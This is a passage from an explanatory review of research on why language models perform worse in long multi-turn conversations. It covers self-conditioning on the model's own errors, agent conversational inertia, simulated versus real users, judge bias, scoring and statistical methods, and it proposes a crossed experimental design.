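They also took 85 questions that GPT-4o had answered well on its own and changed only the previous turn, so that it contained a correct but unrelated statement, a false and unrelated one, or a false one on the same subject. The factual score was lower for each version in that order, with by far the largest drop after false statements on the same subject. Some drop was likely in any rerun because the questions were chosen for GPT-4o's good answers, but that can't explain the differences between the three versions. The order fits the padding experiments, in which text that competes with the right answer hurt performance the most.

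Earlier replies seem to matter less when the model has access to better information. Qwen2.5-7B's factual score in multi-turn conversations was 17.7% without search and 40.2% when it could search documents before the last question only. Searching before every question, which should have improved the earlier replies as well, raised the score only to 41.0%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind *Beyond Continuity*, report the most precise experiment of this kind in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The model gets a list of 100 five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the user names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models tested get the first turn right nearly every time.

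Long tasks fail even if a model never gets worse, because small risks add up. If each turn succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

P(no mistake in t turns) = pᵗ

A model that gets each turn right with probability p = 0.99 has a 37% chance of completing 100 turns without a mistake. Errors accumulate this way even if p stays constant. To test whether p itself falls, Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong.

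Accuracy does fall over the conversation, which could be due to the growing history or the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with totals in the usual format, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Every version has the same number of turns and nearly the same number of tokens.

Even with no errors in the history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1. This part of the decline must come from the added turns and tokens, whose effects the experiment doesn't separate. Larger models declined less, and Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100.

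Planted errors lowered accuracy further, and more errors lowered it more. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make a mistake when its earlier replies contain mistakes. Size didn't prevent this, since the three very large models that did so well with an error-free history also got worse as the share of errors rose.

The models are unlikely to have been marked wrong for correcting the planted errors. A model that gave the true total would be marked wrong, because its answer would not follow from the false total before it. But these models had to answer without reasoning first, and under that condition even the largest could not reliably add more than about six numbers in one turn, far fewer than the hundred it would have had to recalculate.

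The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that think before answering, which were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong totals as after a correct one. Prompting a model to work step by step or to check its earlier answers did not eliminate the effect. The researchers suggest that training which rewards correct results makes a model less likely to continue a pattern. They also noticed that the thinking models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

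Reasoning models may still be affected by their own mistakes in other tasks. In this task the user's messages contain everything the model needs, so it can ignore its earlier replies. But if a user asks for a change to the program from turn 3, the model has to read that program, including its bugs. Huang and colleagues found mistakes carrying over in GPT-5.2's answers when it was reasoning at a medium setting.

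For models that answer directly, keeping only the most recent turns also reduced the problem. That works here because the model needs only the last total.

### Imitating earlier replies

A model could also copy earlier replies that contain no error. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies this in agents, models that choose an action each turn after the environment reports what happened. The eight environments include a maze, simulated household tasks and web shopping. An agent that has just walked into a dead end may keep trying the same kind of move, which the researchers call conversational inertia.

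Their main evidence is about attention. While writing each token of a reply, the model gave unusually high weight to tokens near the same position in its earlier replies, which shows up as diagonal lines on a plot of the weights. As the history grew, the share of attention on earlier replies rose, while the share on the environment's messages stayed about the same.

This fits copying, but the copying may be harmless. Agents usually write in a fixed format, such as a thought followed by an action, so tokens at the same position in different replies often play the same role. A model could use the old reply to get the format right and still choose a new action. Li and colleagues also found that the amount of attention Qwen3-14B placed on a reply did not distinguish the edits that helped from those that changed nothing.

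Wan and colleagues also had the model choose two actions at each step, one after reading the whole history and another after reading only the recent turns. The agent always carried out the long-history action, so the model made both choices in the same situation at the next step too. They then trained the model to prefer the short-history action wherever the two differed, without checking which was better. If long histories led to worse choices, this training should help.

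Qwen3-8B's average score rose by 2.0 to 4.6 points, depending on how much history it was given. Llama 3.1 8B's changed by between −0.4 and +0.6 points, which is close to zero. The results therefore support the argument that shorter histories produce better actions in one of the two trained models.

Without this training, the average scores over the eight environments were:

| Model | Whole history | Last 6 turns | Cut back to 1 turn whenever it reaches 12 | Same cut, with a summary |
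|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

Every model did worst with the whole history, and adding a summary to the periodic cut did not improve any model's average. But the shortest history was not the best, as Qwen3-8B scored 62.2 when the researchers cut its history back after every second turn and 68.9 when they let it reach twelve turns. An agent in a maze, for example, has to know where it has already been. In the household and shopping tasks, GPT-4o-mini did better with the whole history than with the last six turns.

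All these comparisons, including the one with identical situations, remove the environment's messages along with the model's replies. They reduce tokens, turns and own replies at once, so they can't show that imitation makes long histories harmful. To test this, an experimenter could edit only the replies. The edit would keep every message from the environment and every action the agent took, but reword the text around the actions and vary its order and length, so that the old replies no longer match the new one in wording or structure. If the agent then stopped repeating itself, imitation of the earlier wording would be the likely cause. If it still repeated the same failed actions, the cause would have to be something else in the history, such as the repeated actions themselves.

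## Simulated users, replayed transcripts and scoring

If an experimenter edits one of the model's earlier replies in a live chat, the user may respond differently, and the new message can affect the last answer as much as the edit does. So the result of an experiment on any of the four causes depends partly on who plays the user. It also depends on how the researchers score the answers.

### Two paths from an earlier reply to the last answer

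An earlier reply can affect the last answer in two ways:

- earlier reply → history that the model reads → last answer
- earlier reply → what the user writes next → last answer

In the city trip example, the model may leave the museum out of Wednesday's schedule because it reads its own earlier mistake about the closing day. The user has also read the mistake, and may have written "let's do the museum on Thursday, then". If the experimenter corrects the model's reply and replays the recorded user messages, the request for Thursday remains, so the model still leaves the museum out of Wednesday. The replay then shows no effect from the mistake, even though the mistake caused the omission.

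Here are invented scores for the same chat under three conditions:

| Earlier reply | User's later messages | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Recorded | 60 |
| Corrected | Recorded | 70 |
| Corrected | New, written after the corrected reply | 85 |

The measured gain is 10 points in replay and 25 points in a live run. The 15-point difference comes from changes in what the user says in response to the model. Li and colleagues note that their replayed results exclude this effect.

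A service that deletes or summarizes old replies in the background needs the figure of 10, because the user has already read and reacted to the originals. A developer who wants to train the model to give better replies needs the 25. However, a live run can't hold the other causes fixed, because a better reply may end the chat two turns sooner, which also changes the number of tokens.

Another problem with replay is that some recorded messages no longer make sense after the edit. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (2021) examined this problem in systems that answer a series of questions. Researchers usually tested these systems with human reference answers in the history, but the resulting scores did not reflect how the systems did with people. The paper proposes putting the system's own answers in the history and rewriting only the questions that become invalid, which keeps most of the control that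 replay offers.

The choice between a fixed and a reactive user can affect scores as much as many of the effects under study. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 490 scenarios in which the user's requirements build up or change during the chat. Models scored 7.0 points higher when the user disclosed facts on a fixed plan than when the user reacted to the model's replies. Reusing conversations recorded with another model caused large changes in scores, both up and down.

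### How simulated users differ from people

Live experiments with people are slow and expensive, so most researchers have a language model play the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench test. The same customer-service model succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

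The simulated users made the job easier. They tended to give a name, an email address and an order number at once, where a person might just ask for help with a return. Short messages made up 29.0% of the people's messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's. This is a problem for studies of turn count because late disclosure seems to cause much of the loss in sharded conversations, and a simulated user who discloses everything at the start removes that delay.

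*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) found that changing only the model that played the user raised the success rate on τ-bench's shopping tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. The researchers also had people play the user in 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. Participants in the United States succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that had failed in all five simulated runs, and 39.0% of the time on tasks that had succeeded in three of the five. The researchers conclude that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderate ones.

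Some of that pattern would appear even if people and simulators did not differ. A task with a true success rate of 30.8% has about a 16% chance of failing five times in a row, which would make it look impossible. Averaged over the six levels, the success rate is 50% by design for simulated users and was 45.2% for participants, so the overall gap is fairly small.

For an experiment that compares two conditions, a constant error in the simulated user may not matter, because it cancels. What matters is whether the simulated user changes its behavior as a person would when the model's replies change. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, a different author from the Huang of the placeholder study, tested this on logged chats. The table shows how often the next user message disputed what the model had said:

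| Who writes the next message | After the model disagrees with the user | After it agrees | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (about 200 chats) | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |

Opus disputes far too much, but it does react to disagreement, while Luna, whose overall rate is closer to the human one, doesn't react to it at all. Luna reacts to errors instead. When the model agreed with a claim that a judge considered false, Luna objected 58.1% of the time and real users 12.2%. The judge was a related OpenAI model, so "false" partly means false according to that family of models. In an experiment on whether a model's mistakes carry over, a simulated user like Luna would correct many mistakes that a person would let pass, so the harm would look smaller than it is.

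*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) found that an intervention can also shift a simulated user's hidden attributes, so the experiment compares two different populations. It proposes negative controls, which are outcomes that the intervention could not affect. For example, if simulated users in the long-chat condition report being older than those in the short-chat condition, something besides length has changed.

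In *PRISM-X* (2026), people's conversations varied more in topic than those of the simulated users meant to imitate them. Simulated chats may therefore contain too little topical distance for experiments on topic drift. The simulated users also agreed more readily, averaging 3.41 on a sycophancy scale, compared with 1.18 for people.

More favorable evidence comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which has 909 annotated conversations on math tutoring and document writing. Simulators given a user profile reached a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human judgments of the assistants. That is good enough to rank models roughly, but it doesn't show that a simulator reacts correctly to an edited reply, which needs a separate test. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) includes one for coding sessions. It reruns a session with one agent that repeats the actions the real user objected to and another that avoids them,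 then checks whether the simulated user's session goes better with the second agent.

### Checks on the sharded conversations

Laban and Hayashi report that fewer than 5% of the conversations they inspected contained an error by the simulated user, the program that classifies replies or the program that extracts answers, and that fewer than 2% contained one that put the tested model at a disadvantage. Their more detailed results suggest that the 5% is a rate per message. The classifier labelled 95.2% of replies correctly, so the chance of at least one wrong label over five replies would be 1 − 0.952⁵, or 22%. But most of these errors did no damage, and the researchers judged 97.8% of the inspected conversations valid, so simulation errors of this kind can't explain a 26-point drop.

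The inspection shows that the simulated user followed its instructions, but not that it behaved like a person. Laban and Hayashi expect real conversations to go worse, since real users misunderstand things and give up. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) seems to support them. When a model trained to write like a user replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user, the sharded conversations varied more and the assistant scored lower. However, Zhou and colleagues also saw low success with that user model, and they blame its poor instruction following. A simulated user that accidentally leaves out facts lowers the score without being realistic.

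The simulated user is also a source of randomness. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* shows one shard from several runs, once as "It was based on the 2010 census" and once as "the population I mean was based on the 2010 census". To see how much randomness matters, Laban and Hayashi varied the temperature of both the tested model and the simulated user, with 40 instructions and 20 runs of each. The table gives unreliability, the gap between a good run and a bad one:

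| Condition | GPT-4o at 1.0 | GPT-4o at 0 | GPT-4o-mini at 1.0 | GPT-4o-mini at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 17.8 | 2.8 | 16.0 | 6.8 |
| All shards in one message | 20.2 | 5.8 | 20.2 | 9.5 |
| Sharded, user at 1.0 | 41.0 | 31.8 | 49.8 | 51.0 |
| Sharded, user at 0 | 35.8 | 29.7 | 38.5 | 30.5 |

For single messages, setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the unreliability, leaving 2.8 points. In sharded conversations, about 30 points remain even when the simulated user and the assistant both run at 0. Because answers to these tasks are either right or wrong, 2.8 points means that roughly one of the 40 instructions gave mixed results, and 30 points means that roughly twelve did.

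The likely reason is that temperature 0 is not fully deterministic. Small rounding differences in the hardware can change one word of an early reply, which leads the simulated user to pick a different shard, and the two runs diverge. The user's own randomness also contributes, at least for GPT-4o-mini, whose unreliability fell from 51.0 to 30.5 when only the user's temperature changed. Replaying one fixed set of user messages would show how much of the remaining 30 points comes from variation in the user's messages, but the temperature test didn't include a replay.

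Some newer models can't be run at a temperature of 0. Arjmandi found this with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so he tested them at their default temperature. Repeating each run is the only reliable way to account for random variation in the results.

### One attempt or several

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of a correct answer each time it tries. If the conversation ends at the first correct attempt, as in Laban and Hayashi's study, the chance of success over n attempts is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, by the same rule as for repeated reruns. If only the last reply counts, as in Li and colleagues' study, it stays at 40%:

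| Attempts | Ends at first correct answer | Last reply only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 40% |
| 5 | 92% | 40% |

Suppose the same model gets 60% on a fresh request with one attempt. Its score in the conversation is 20 points lower if we count only the last reply, but appears 32 points higher if we accept the first correct answer in five attempts, even though the model's answers are the same in both cases.

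The 92% assumes that a failed attempt doesn't change the next one's chance of success, which is rarely true. If half the tasks have a 70% chance per attempt and the other half 10%, the average is still 40%, but five attempts succeed only 70% of the time because the hard tasks keep failing. If some tasks always succeed and the rest never do, extra attempts add nothing. In a conversation, the model may also repeat its first mistake, and early attempts at a sharded task have little chance because facts are still missing. The true advantage of several attempts is therefore between zero and the figures in the table.

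This makes it risky to compare drops across studies. GPT-4o lost 28 points on average over the six sharded tasks in Laban and Hayashi's study and 19 in Li and colleagues'. Li and colleagues counted only the last reply, a stricter rule that should have produced the larger drop, so other differences, such as temperature, must have outweighed it. Within one study, researchers can avoid the problem by scoring the last reply in every condition or by giving the fresh request as many attempts as the conversation gets.

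### Judges that read the history

When no program can check an answer, researchers often use a language model to judge it. If the judge reads the whole conversation, it has the same long input as the model under test, and its judgments may degrade in the same way.

Huang and colleagues raised this concern about their own GPT-5 judge and tried a second version that was given only the user's earlier messages. With the first judge, quality held up for just one model in four when placeholders replaced the earlier replies. With the second, placeholders often did about as well as the full history. It isn't obvious which judge is right. A judge given the old replies may favor an answer that continues them, but without them it can't detect a contradiction.

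In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an effect came from the judge. They took five real role-playing chats of more than 20 turns, kept the user's messages, and rewrote the character's replies to be better or worse. Four models then continued each version. Compared with the original history, the better one raised the models' scores by about 0.21 on a five-point scale and the worse one lowered them by about 0.13, a difference of 0.34 between the two.

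The researchers then kept the continuations fixed and swapped the history shown to the judge. The text of the continuations accounted for +0.49 and the visible history for −0.16, for a total of 0.33. The judge appears to have marked a continuation down when it followed good writing, perhaps by contrast. A study with only the usual judge would have missed about a third of the effect on the models.

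In *TurnFlow*, Chen and colleagues use a language model only to extract evidence from the final reply, and fixed rules decide whether the reply passes. But programmed checks can also be wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' τ-bench study, participants judged 70.6% of the interactions that failed the automatic check to be successes. The participants couldn't see the shop's database, so some of them may have been wrong, but a check that accepts only one final state will also reject some good outcomes.

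### Ceilings and estimated token counts

A test can also be too easy to show an effect. GPT-5.5 scored 0.93 on the full inputs in Arjmandi's BABILong test, so removing filler could have raised its score by at most 0.07. High scores can also hide harm. A fall from 99% to 97% is only two points but triples the number of failures, and the same history might lower scores on harder problems by 20 points. An experimenter comparing an easy task with a hard one could then mistake a ceiling effect for an interaction. It helps to pick tasks that the model solves perhaps 60 to 80% of the time with no earlier conversation. The runs used to pick the tasks must be separate from the scored runs, or chance will make the picked tasks look different in the second round.

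Length is easy to mismeasure. Li and colleagues matched their long placeholders to the original replies by counting stretches of text between spaces. By that count, the line of Python code

`total=sum(values[1:])/len(values)`

is one unit, and a single "Acknowledged" replaces it. At four characters to a token, the line is about eight tokens and the placeholder about three. For replies full of code, the "length-matched" history was therefore probably still a good deal shorter than the original. Arjmandi avoided this by recording the token counts that the model's provider reported.

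### Comparing the same tasks

Tasks differ more in difficulty than most conditions differ in effect. A good experiment therefore runs the same tasks in every condition and looks at the change in each one. Here are two invented experiments with 100 tasks each:

| | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both conditions | 68 | 56 |
| Right only when fresh | 12 | 24 |
| Right only when late | 2 | 14 |
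| Wrong in both | 18 | 6 |
| Total right when fresh | 80 | 80 |
| Total right when late | 70 | 70 |
| p-value, ignoring the pairs | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| p-value, McNemar's test | 0.013 | 0.14 |

The totals are identical in both experiments, so a test that treats the two conditions as unrelated groups gives the same non-significant result for each. McNemar's test uses only the tasks whose result changed. In A, 12 of the 14 changes were for the worse. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 1.3% of the time. In B, 24 of the 38 changes were for the worse, which could easily happen by chance.

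In Li and colleagues' neutralization results, 303 failures became successes and 195 successes became failures. McNemar's statistic for these counts is (303 − 195)² / (303 + 195), or 23.4, which would occur by chance about once in a million times. Comparing both directions is more reliable than counting rescued failures alone, because simply rerunning unselected conversations should flip answers about equally often each way. But the one-in-a-million figure overstates the evidence, because the same task appears with up to five models and those results are not independent.

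For graded scores, the usual choice is Wilcoxon's signed-rank test. It ranks the changes by size, ignoring their direction, and then compares the rank total of the gains with that of the losses. Because the test uses ranks instead of the sizes themselves, one enormous change can't decide the result alone.

Results from one conversation also belong together. Li and colleagues' 1,440 single-reply edits came from only 237 conversations. If the effects of edits within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5, six edits per conversation carry as much information as

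1,440 / (1 + 5 × 0.5) = 411

independent ones. The remedy is to resample by conversation, as Li and colleagues did. A program draws 237 conversations at random, with repeats allowed, keeps all the edits of each one, and recalculates the average. After 10,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the averages form the confidence interval. Drawing single edits instead would usually make the interval too narrow.

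Running more tests makes a false positive more likely. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, until a p-value is above its limit. That result and all the remaining ones are treated as not significant. With p-values of 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. The first result is significant, but the second p-value is above its limit, so the third result isn't significant either, although its p-value is below 0.05.

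Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a conclusion. When Arjmandi removed the irrelevant turns from long chats, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose by 0.198, with a 95% interval from 0.055 to 0.335. The interval alone suggests a benefit, but after Holm's correction over all the comparisons in the paper, the Wilcoxon p-value was 0.883, which is not statistically significant.

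## An experiment that varies all four causes at once

Each experiment so far changes one or two causes and leaves at least one confound. A crossed design tests every combination of the causes' levels. With two levels each for token count, turn count, topic and the model's own replies, there are 16 kinds of history, all followed by the same request.

Testing the causes in combination also reveals interactions between them, which separate experiments miss. Chen and colleagues tested the number of turns, the length of the history and the quality of earlier replies one at a time. They varied length with Qwen2.5-7B and planted errors with GPT-4o, so their results can't show whether an error does more damage in a long history than in a short one.

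### What earlier experiments varied

*Is Length Really A Liability?* (Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni, 2026) seems to report the closest published experiment, which crosses five conversation lengths with four kinds of history. Each conversation ended with one of 999 yes/no questions, asked on turn 1, 6, 11, 16 or 21. The earlier turns were procedural confirmations, messages on the question's subject, vague messages about invented things, or attempts to push the model toward the wrong answer.

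Whether longer conversations hurt Qwen2.5-7B depended on the kind of history. The odds of a right answer over a wrong one fell with length when the history was misleading, rose when it consisted of procedural confirmations, and showed no clear trend with the other two kinds. But "length" here combines turns, tokens and the model's own replies, and the four histories differ in more than topic.

DeepSeek-7B, one of the three models, also had a doubtful baseline. When asked the question alone, it was right 14% of the time, wrong 44% and unsure 42%. Only about a quarter of its definite answers were right, while random guessing would get about half right, which suggests a problem with the format or the scoring. Its large gains in longer conversations may therefore be weak evidence of what it knew.

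A few other experiments cross two causes. Eisenstein and colleagues ran two Gemini Flash models on every combination of turn budget and token budget. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking did somewhat better with more turns when the players had at least 1,024 tokens in total, four times the main budget. The researchers attribute this to the extra tokens, which let players describe their boards more fully.

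Adding turns to an existing conversation usually changes several causes at once. When Singh and colleagues added one or two turns to their test conversations, scores fell by about 7.9% if the new turns diverted the conversation and by 2.5 to 3% for two other kinds of turn. They relate the drop to longer inputs, but all three versions add one or two turns, so the content probably matters too.

In the table below, "varied" means that the experimenters set the cause on purpose, and "moved" means that it changed as a side effect.

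| Study and comparison | Tokens | Turns | Topic | Own replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and Hayashi, one message or several | Moved | Varied | Fixed | Moved |
| Liu, neutral or competing text at several lengths | Varied | Fixed | Varied, as kind of text | None |
| Rodionov and colleagues, plays before a problem | Varied | Fixed | Moved | None |
| Hankache and colleagues, science or other quizzes | Varied | Moved | Varied | None |
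| Chen and colleagues, history in one message | Nearly fixed | Varied | Fixed | Same text, new label |
| Eisenstein and colleagues, equal token budgets | Fixed as a limit only | Varied | Fixed | Moved |
| Singh and colleagues, added distracting turns | Moved | Varied | Varied | Moved |
| Myung, one message or a longer chat | Moved | Varied | Varied in some tasks | Moved in some tasks |
| Neergaard and colleagues, length and kind of history | Moved | Varied | Varied | Moved |
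| Sinha and colleagues, planted errors at different turns | Moved | Varied | Fixed | Varied |
| Huang and colleagues, placeholders for replies | Moved | Fixed | Fixed | Varied |
| Li and colleagues, length-matched placeholders | Nearly fixed | Fixed | Moved | Varied |
| Şenol, short tasks with or without replies | Moved | Moved | Fixed | Varied |

No row has more than two causes that the experimenters varied, and in some rows those two changed together.

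### The sixteen cells

The design below uses histories of 4,000 or 32,000 tokens, divided into 2 or 16 turns. The history is about the same topic as the final request or an unrelated one. In the model's slots, it has either the tested model's own replies or neutral text of the same length. The numbers identify the cells:

| History | Same topic, own replies | Same topic, neutral text | Unrelated topic, own replies | Unrelated topic, neutral text |
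|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens, 2 turns | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4,000 tokens, 16 turns | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 32,000 tokens, 2 turns | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 32,000 tokens, 16 turns | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |

The last message in every cell is the same request, word for word. It restates all the facts and instructions that the answer needs, including the format, so late disclosure does not affect the result. The model answers once, and the same program scores the answer in every cell.

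These rules matter because the type of conversation can affect how much performance falls. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang et al., 2025) turned single coding requests into three-message conversations in three ways. GPT-5 wrote correct and secure code 51.4% of the time from the single request. That fell to 34.9% when each message added a feature, 40.0% when the user revised the request and 44.3% when the user asked for restructured code.

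All three versions have three turns, and the one with the most user text lost the least. But the researchers tested the version that adds features differently from the other two, by first joining the code from all three turns, so some of its larger loss could come from the scoring.

The experiment should include a seventeenth condition, in which the model receives the request with no history. Without it, the 16 cells can only be compared with each other, which shows which histories are worse than others but not whether any of them is worse than having no history.

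For anyone who can't run all 17 conditions, *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) recommends at least three with the same final message: the full history, the user's messages alone, and no history. Şenol ran the first two on 48 sharded math problems. GPT-4o-mini solved 68.8% of them with its own replies in the history and 89.6% with only the user's messages. Mistral-7B solved 6.3% and 35.4%, respectively. With its replies in the history, it often failed because it was still asking for more information at the last turn. Removing the replies also shortens the input and moves the user's messages closer together, so Şenol doesn't attribute the gap to the content of the replies alone.

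### Building two of the cells

Take home electricity and marathon training as the two topics. The final request might be: a flat used 310 kilowatt-hours in 30 days, at \$0.28 each plus \$0.50 a day, so what is the bill? The answer is 310 × 0.28 + 30 × 0.50 = \$101.80. (Real test items would have to be harder, or every cell would score near 100%.)

The experimenter first has to decide who writes the extra text in a long history. If the model wrote seven eighths of it, as in the earlier example of 50-token messages and 350-token replies, a 32,000-token history with 2 turns would need replies of 14,000 tokens. Average replies in the chats collected by Jin and colleagues ranged from about 480 to 810 tokens, depending on the turn. It's more practical to keep the replies at 2,000 tokens in total and let the user paste in longer documents:

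| History | User text per turn | Reply per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens, 2 turns | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4,000 tokens, 16 turns | 125 | 125 |
| 32,000 tokens, 2 turns | 15,000 | 1,000 |
| 32,000 tokens, 16 turns | 1,875 | 125 |

For cell 1 (short, few turns, same topic, own replies), the user sends about 1,000 tokens on how electricity meters work and asks for a detailed explanation. The experimenter generates several replies with the tested model and keeps an uncut one of close to 1,000 tokens. The second turn repeats this procedure with a passage on house wiring, and then the user makes the request about the bill. Neither passage mentions prices, because a rival price would add the effect of competing text to the effect of topic.

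Cell 16 (long, many turns, unrelated topic, neutral text) starts the same way as cell 15. The user sends 16 passages on marathon training, each about 1,875 tokens long, and asks for a short comment on each. The model's replies are about 125 tokens long. The experimenter then replaces each reply with neutral text of the same token count, such as varied sentences confirming that the passage has arrived, and adds the same request about the bill.

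The user's messages come from a script and never refer to the replies, so they make sense in both versions. The script also prevents an earlier reply from affecting the last answer by changing what the user writes next. Each history should also precede a request about marathon training, as in the history-swap test, to separate the effect of topic from the quality of one particular history.

The experiment has to count tokens with the tested model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), Claude splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into 9 tokens, while Gemini and Grok use 5. A history of 32,000 tokens for one model may therefore be noticeably longer or shorter for another.

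Role markers also add to the token count. At 4 tokens per message, a 16-turn history has 112 more marker tokens than a 2-turn one, which is 2.8% of a 4,000-token history. The experimenter can trim the user's text to compensate.

### Combinations that are missing or ambiguous

A single-turn input can't contain the model's own replies, because a reply pasted into the user's message becomes the user's text. Inserting a neutral reply can show the effect of adding a turn without the model's own text, but no experiment can measure how much harm the model's own replies would do in a single-turn input.

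The role tag on a piece of text may itself affect the results. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) changes only the tag and keeps the text byte-identical, which separates the tag's effect from that of the wording. The same test could follow up any low-scoring cell that contains the model's own replies.

The number of turns also can't change without changing either the average turn length or the total length. From cell 1 to cell 5, the average turn shrinks from 2,000 tokens to 250. It is 2,000 tokens in both cell 1 and cell 13, but the history in cell 13 is eight times as long. Any claim that more turns do harm at a fixed total length therefore has to mention that the messages also got shorter.

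Keeping the model's own replies at 2,000 tokens also limits the experiment, because they make up half of a short history but only a sixteenth of a long one. The experiment can test whether the same amount of the model's own text is more harmful in a longer input, but it can't test the effect of 28,000 tokens of that text, an amount closer to what a real long chat contains.

An experimenter who wants to know that could keep the model's share at seven eighths and drop cells 9 to 12, where the replies would be absurdly long. The remaining 12 cells cover three of the four combinations of tokens and turns. Without the fourth, the experimenter can't tell whether extra tokens do more harm when there are more turns.

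Neutral text creates another ambiguity because it has no topic. In cells 1 and 3, the whole history is on the chosen topic, but in cells 2 and 4 only the user's half is. An unrelated topic might seem to do less harm when the replies are neutral because there is less unrelated text. In the long histories, replacing the replies removes only 6% of the text on the topic, so this apparent interaction would nearly disappear. An analyst could then wrongly conclude that the model's own replies make topic changes harmful only in short chats.

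One solution is to add a third kind of reply, written by another model on the same topic and at the same length. *TurnWise* generates its intermediate replies with a strong model for a related reason, to reduce noise in the final turn's score. Comparing the third kind of reply with neutral text shows the effect of having relevant content in the tested model's slots, and comparing it with the tested model's own replies shows the effect of that model writing the content itself. Adding this third kind raises the number of cells from 16 to 24.

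A model's own replies contain more mistakes in some experiments than in others. Comments on a passage about marathons will contain few, so replacing them may have little effect, while replies to hard math problems could be full of errors. Sinha and colleagues found that the share of wrong replies strongly affected accuracy in models that don't think before answering. The experimenter should therefore record how many of the earlier replies were wrong. If they were all correct and replacing them had no effect, that result is evidence only about correct replies.

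### Main effects and interactions

The main effect of a cause is its average effect over all combinations of the other causes. For own replies, it is the average of eight differences: cell 1 minus cell 2, cell 3 minus cell 4, and so on up to cell 15 minus cell 16.

Four causes have four main effects, six two-way interactions, four three-way interactions and one four-way interaction. With the overall average, that makes 16 numbers to estimate from 16 cells.

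A model with only tokens and own replies shows how this works:

score = m + a × L + b × R + c × L × R

L is +½ for a long history and −½ for a short one, and R is +½ for own replies and −½ for neutral text. The overall average is m, the main effects are a and b, and the interaction is c. The full version adds corresponding terms for turns and topic. Here are invented scores:

| | Neutral text | Own replies |
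|---|---|---|
| Short history | 90 | 80 |
| Long history | 88 | 68 |

The average score is 81.5. Extra tokens lower the score by 2 points with neutral text and by 12 with the model's own replies, which averages to a = −7. Replacing neutral text with the model's own replies lowers the score by 10 points in a short history and by 20 in a long one, which averages to b = −15. The interaction c is the difference between the two effects of tokens, −12 − (−2) = −10. With these values, the equation gives 81.5 − 3.5 − 7.5 − 2.5 = 68 for a long history with the model's own replies, which matches the measured score.

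Whether two causes interact can depend on the scale used for the scores. Suppose the four scores were 90, 80, 80 and 64. The second cause lowers the score by 10 points when it acts alone and by 16 points when the first is present, which looks like an interaction. But in odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, 90% is 9 to 1, 80% is 4 to 1 and 64% is 16 to 9. Each cause multiplies the odds by 4/9 whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction on this scale. Neergaard and colleagues use a logistic regression, which works with odds, so their interactions aren't directly comparable with differences in points.

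### Shares of blame depend on the order

In the table with scores of 90, 88, 80 and 68, the two causes together lower the score by 22 points. One might ask how many of those points are due to tokens.

If we add the extra tokens first, the score falls from 90 to 88, and adding the model's own replies then lowers it to 68, so the tokens account for 2 points of the loss and the replies for 20. If we add the replies first, the score falls from 90 to 80, and the tokens then lower it to 68, so the replies account for 10 points and the tokens for 12. Both calculations are correct and both total 22 points, but which cause appears larger depends on the order in which we add them.

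This problem affects any study that removes causes one after another and reports how much of the loss each step recovered. If the causes interact, the results depend on the order of removal.

One solution is to average over all the possible orders. The results are called Shapley values, after Lloyd Shapley, who devised the method for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players:

share of tokens = (2 + 12) / 2 = 7

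share of own replies = (20 + 10) / 2 = 15

With four causes, there are 24 orders to average over. The shares match the main effects in size here, and they would also match with four causes if no interaction involved more than two causes.

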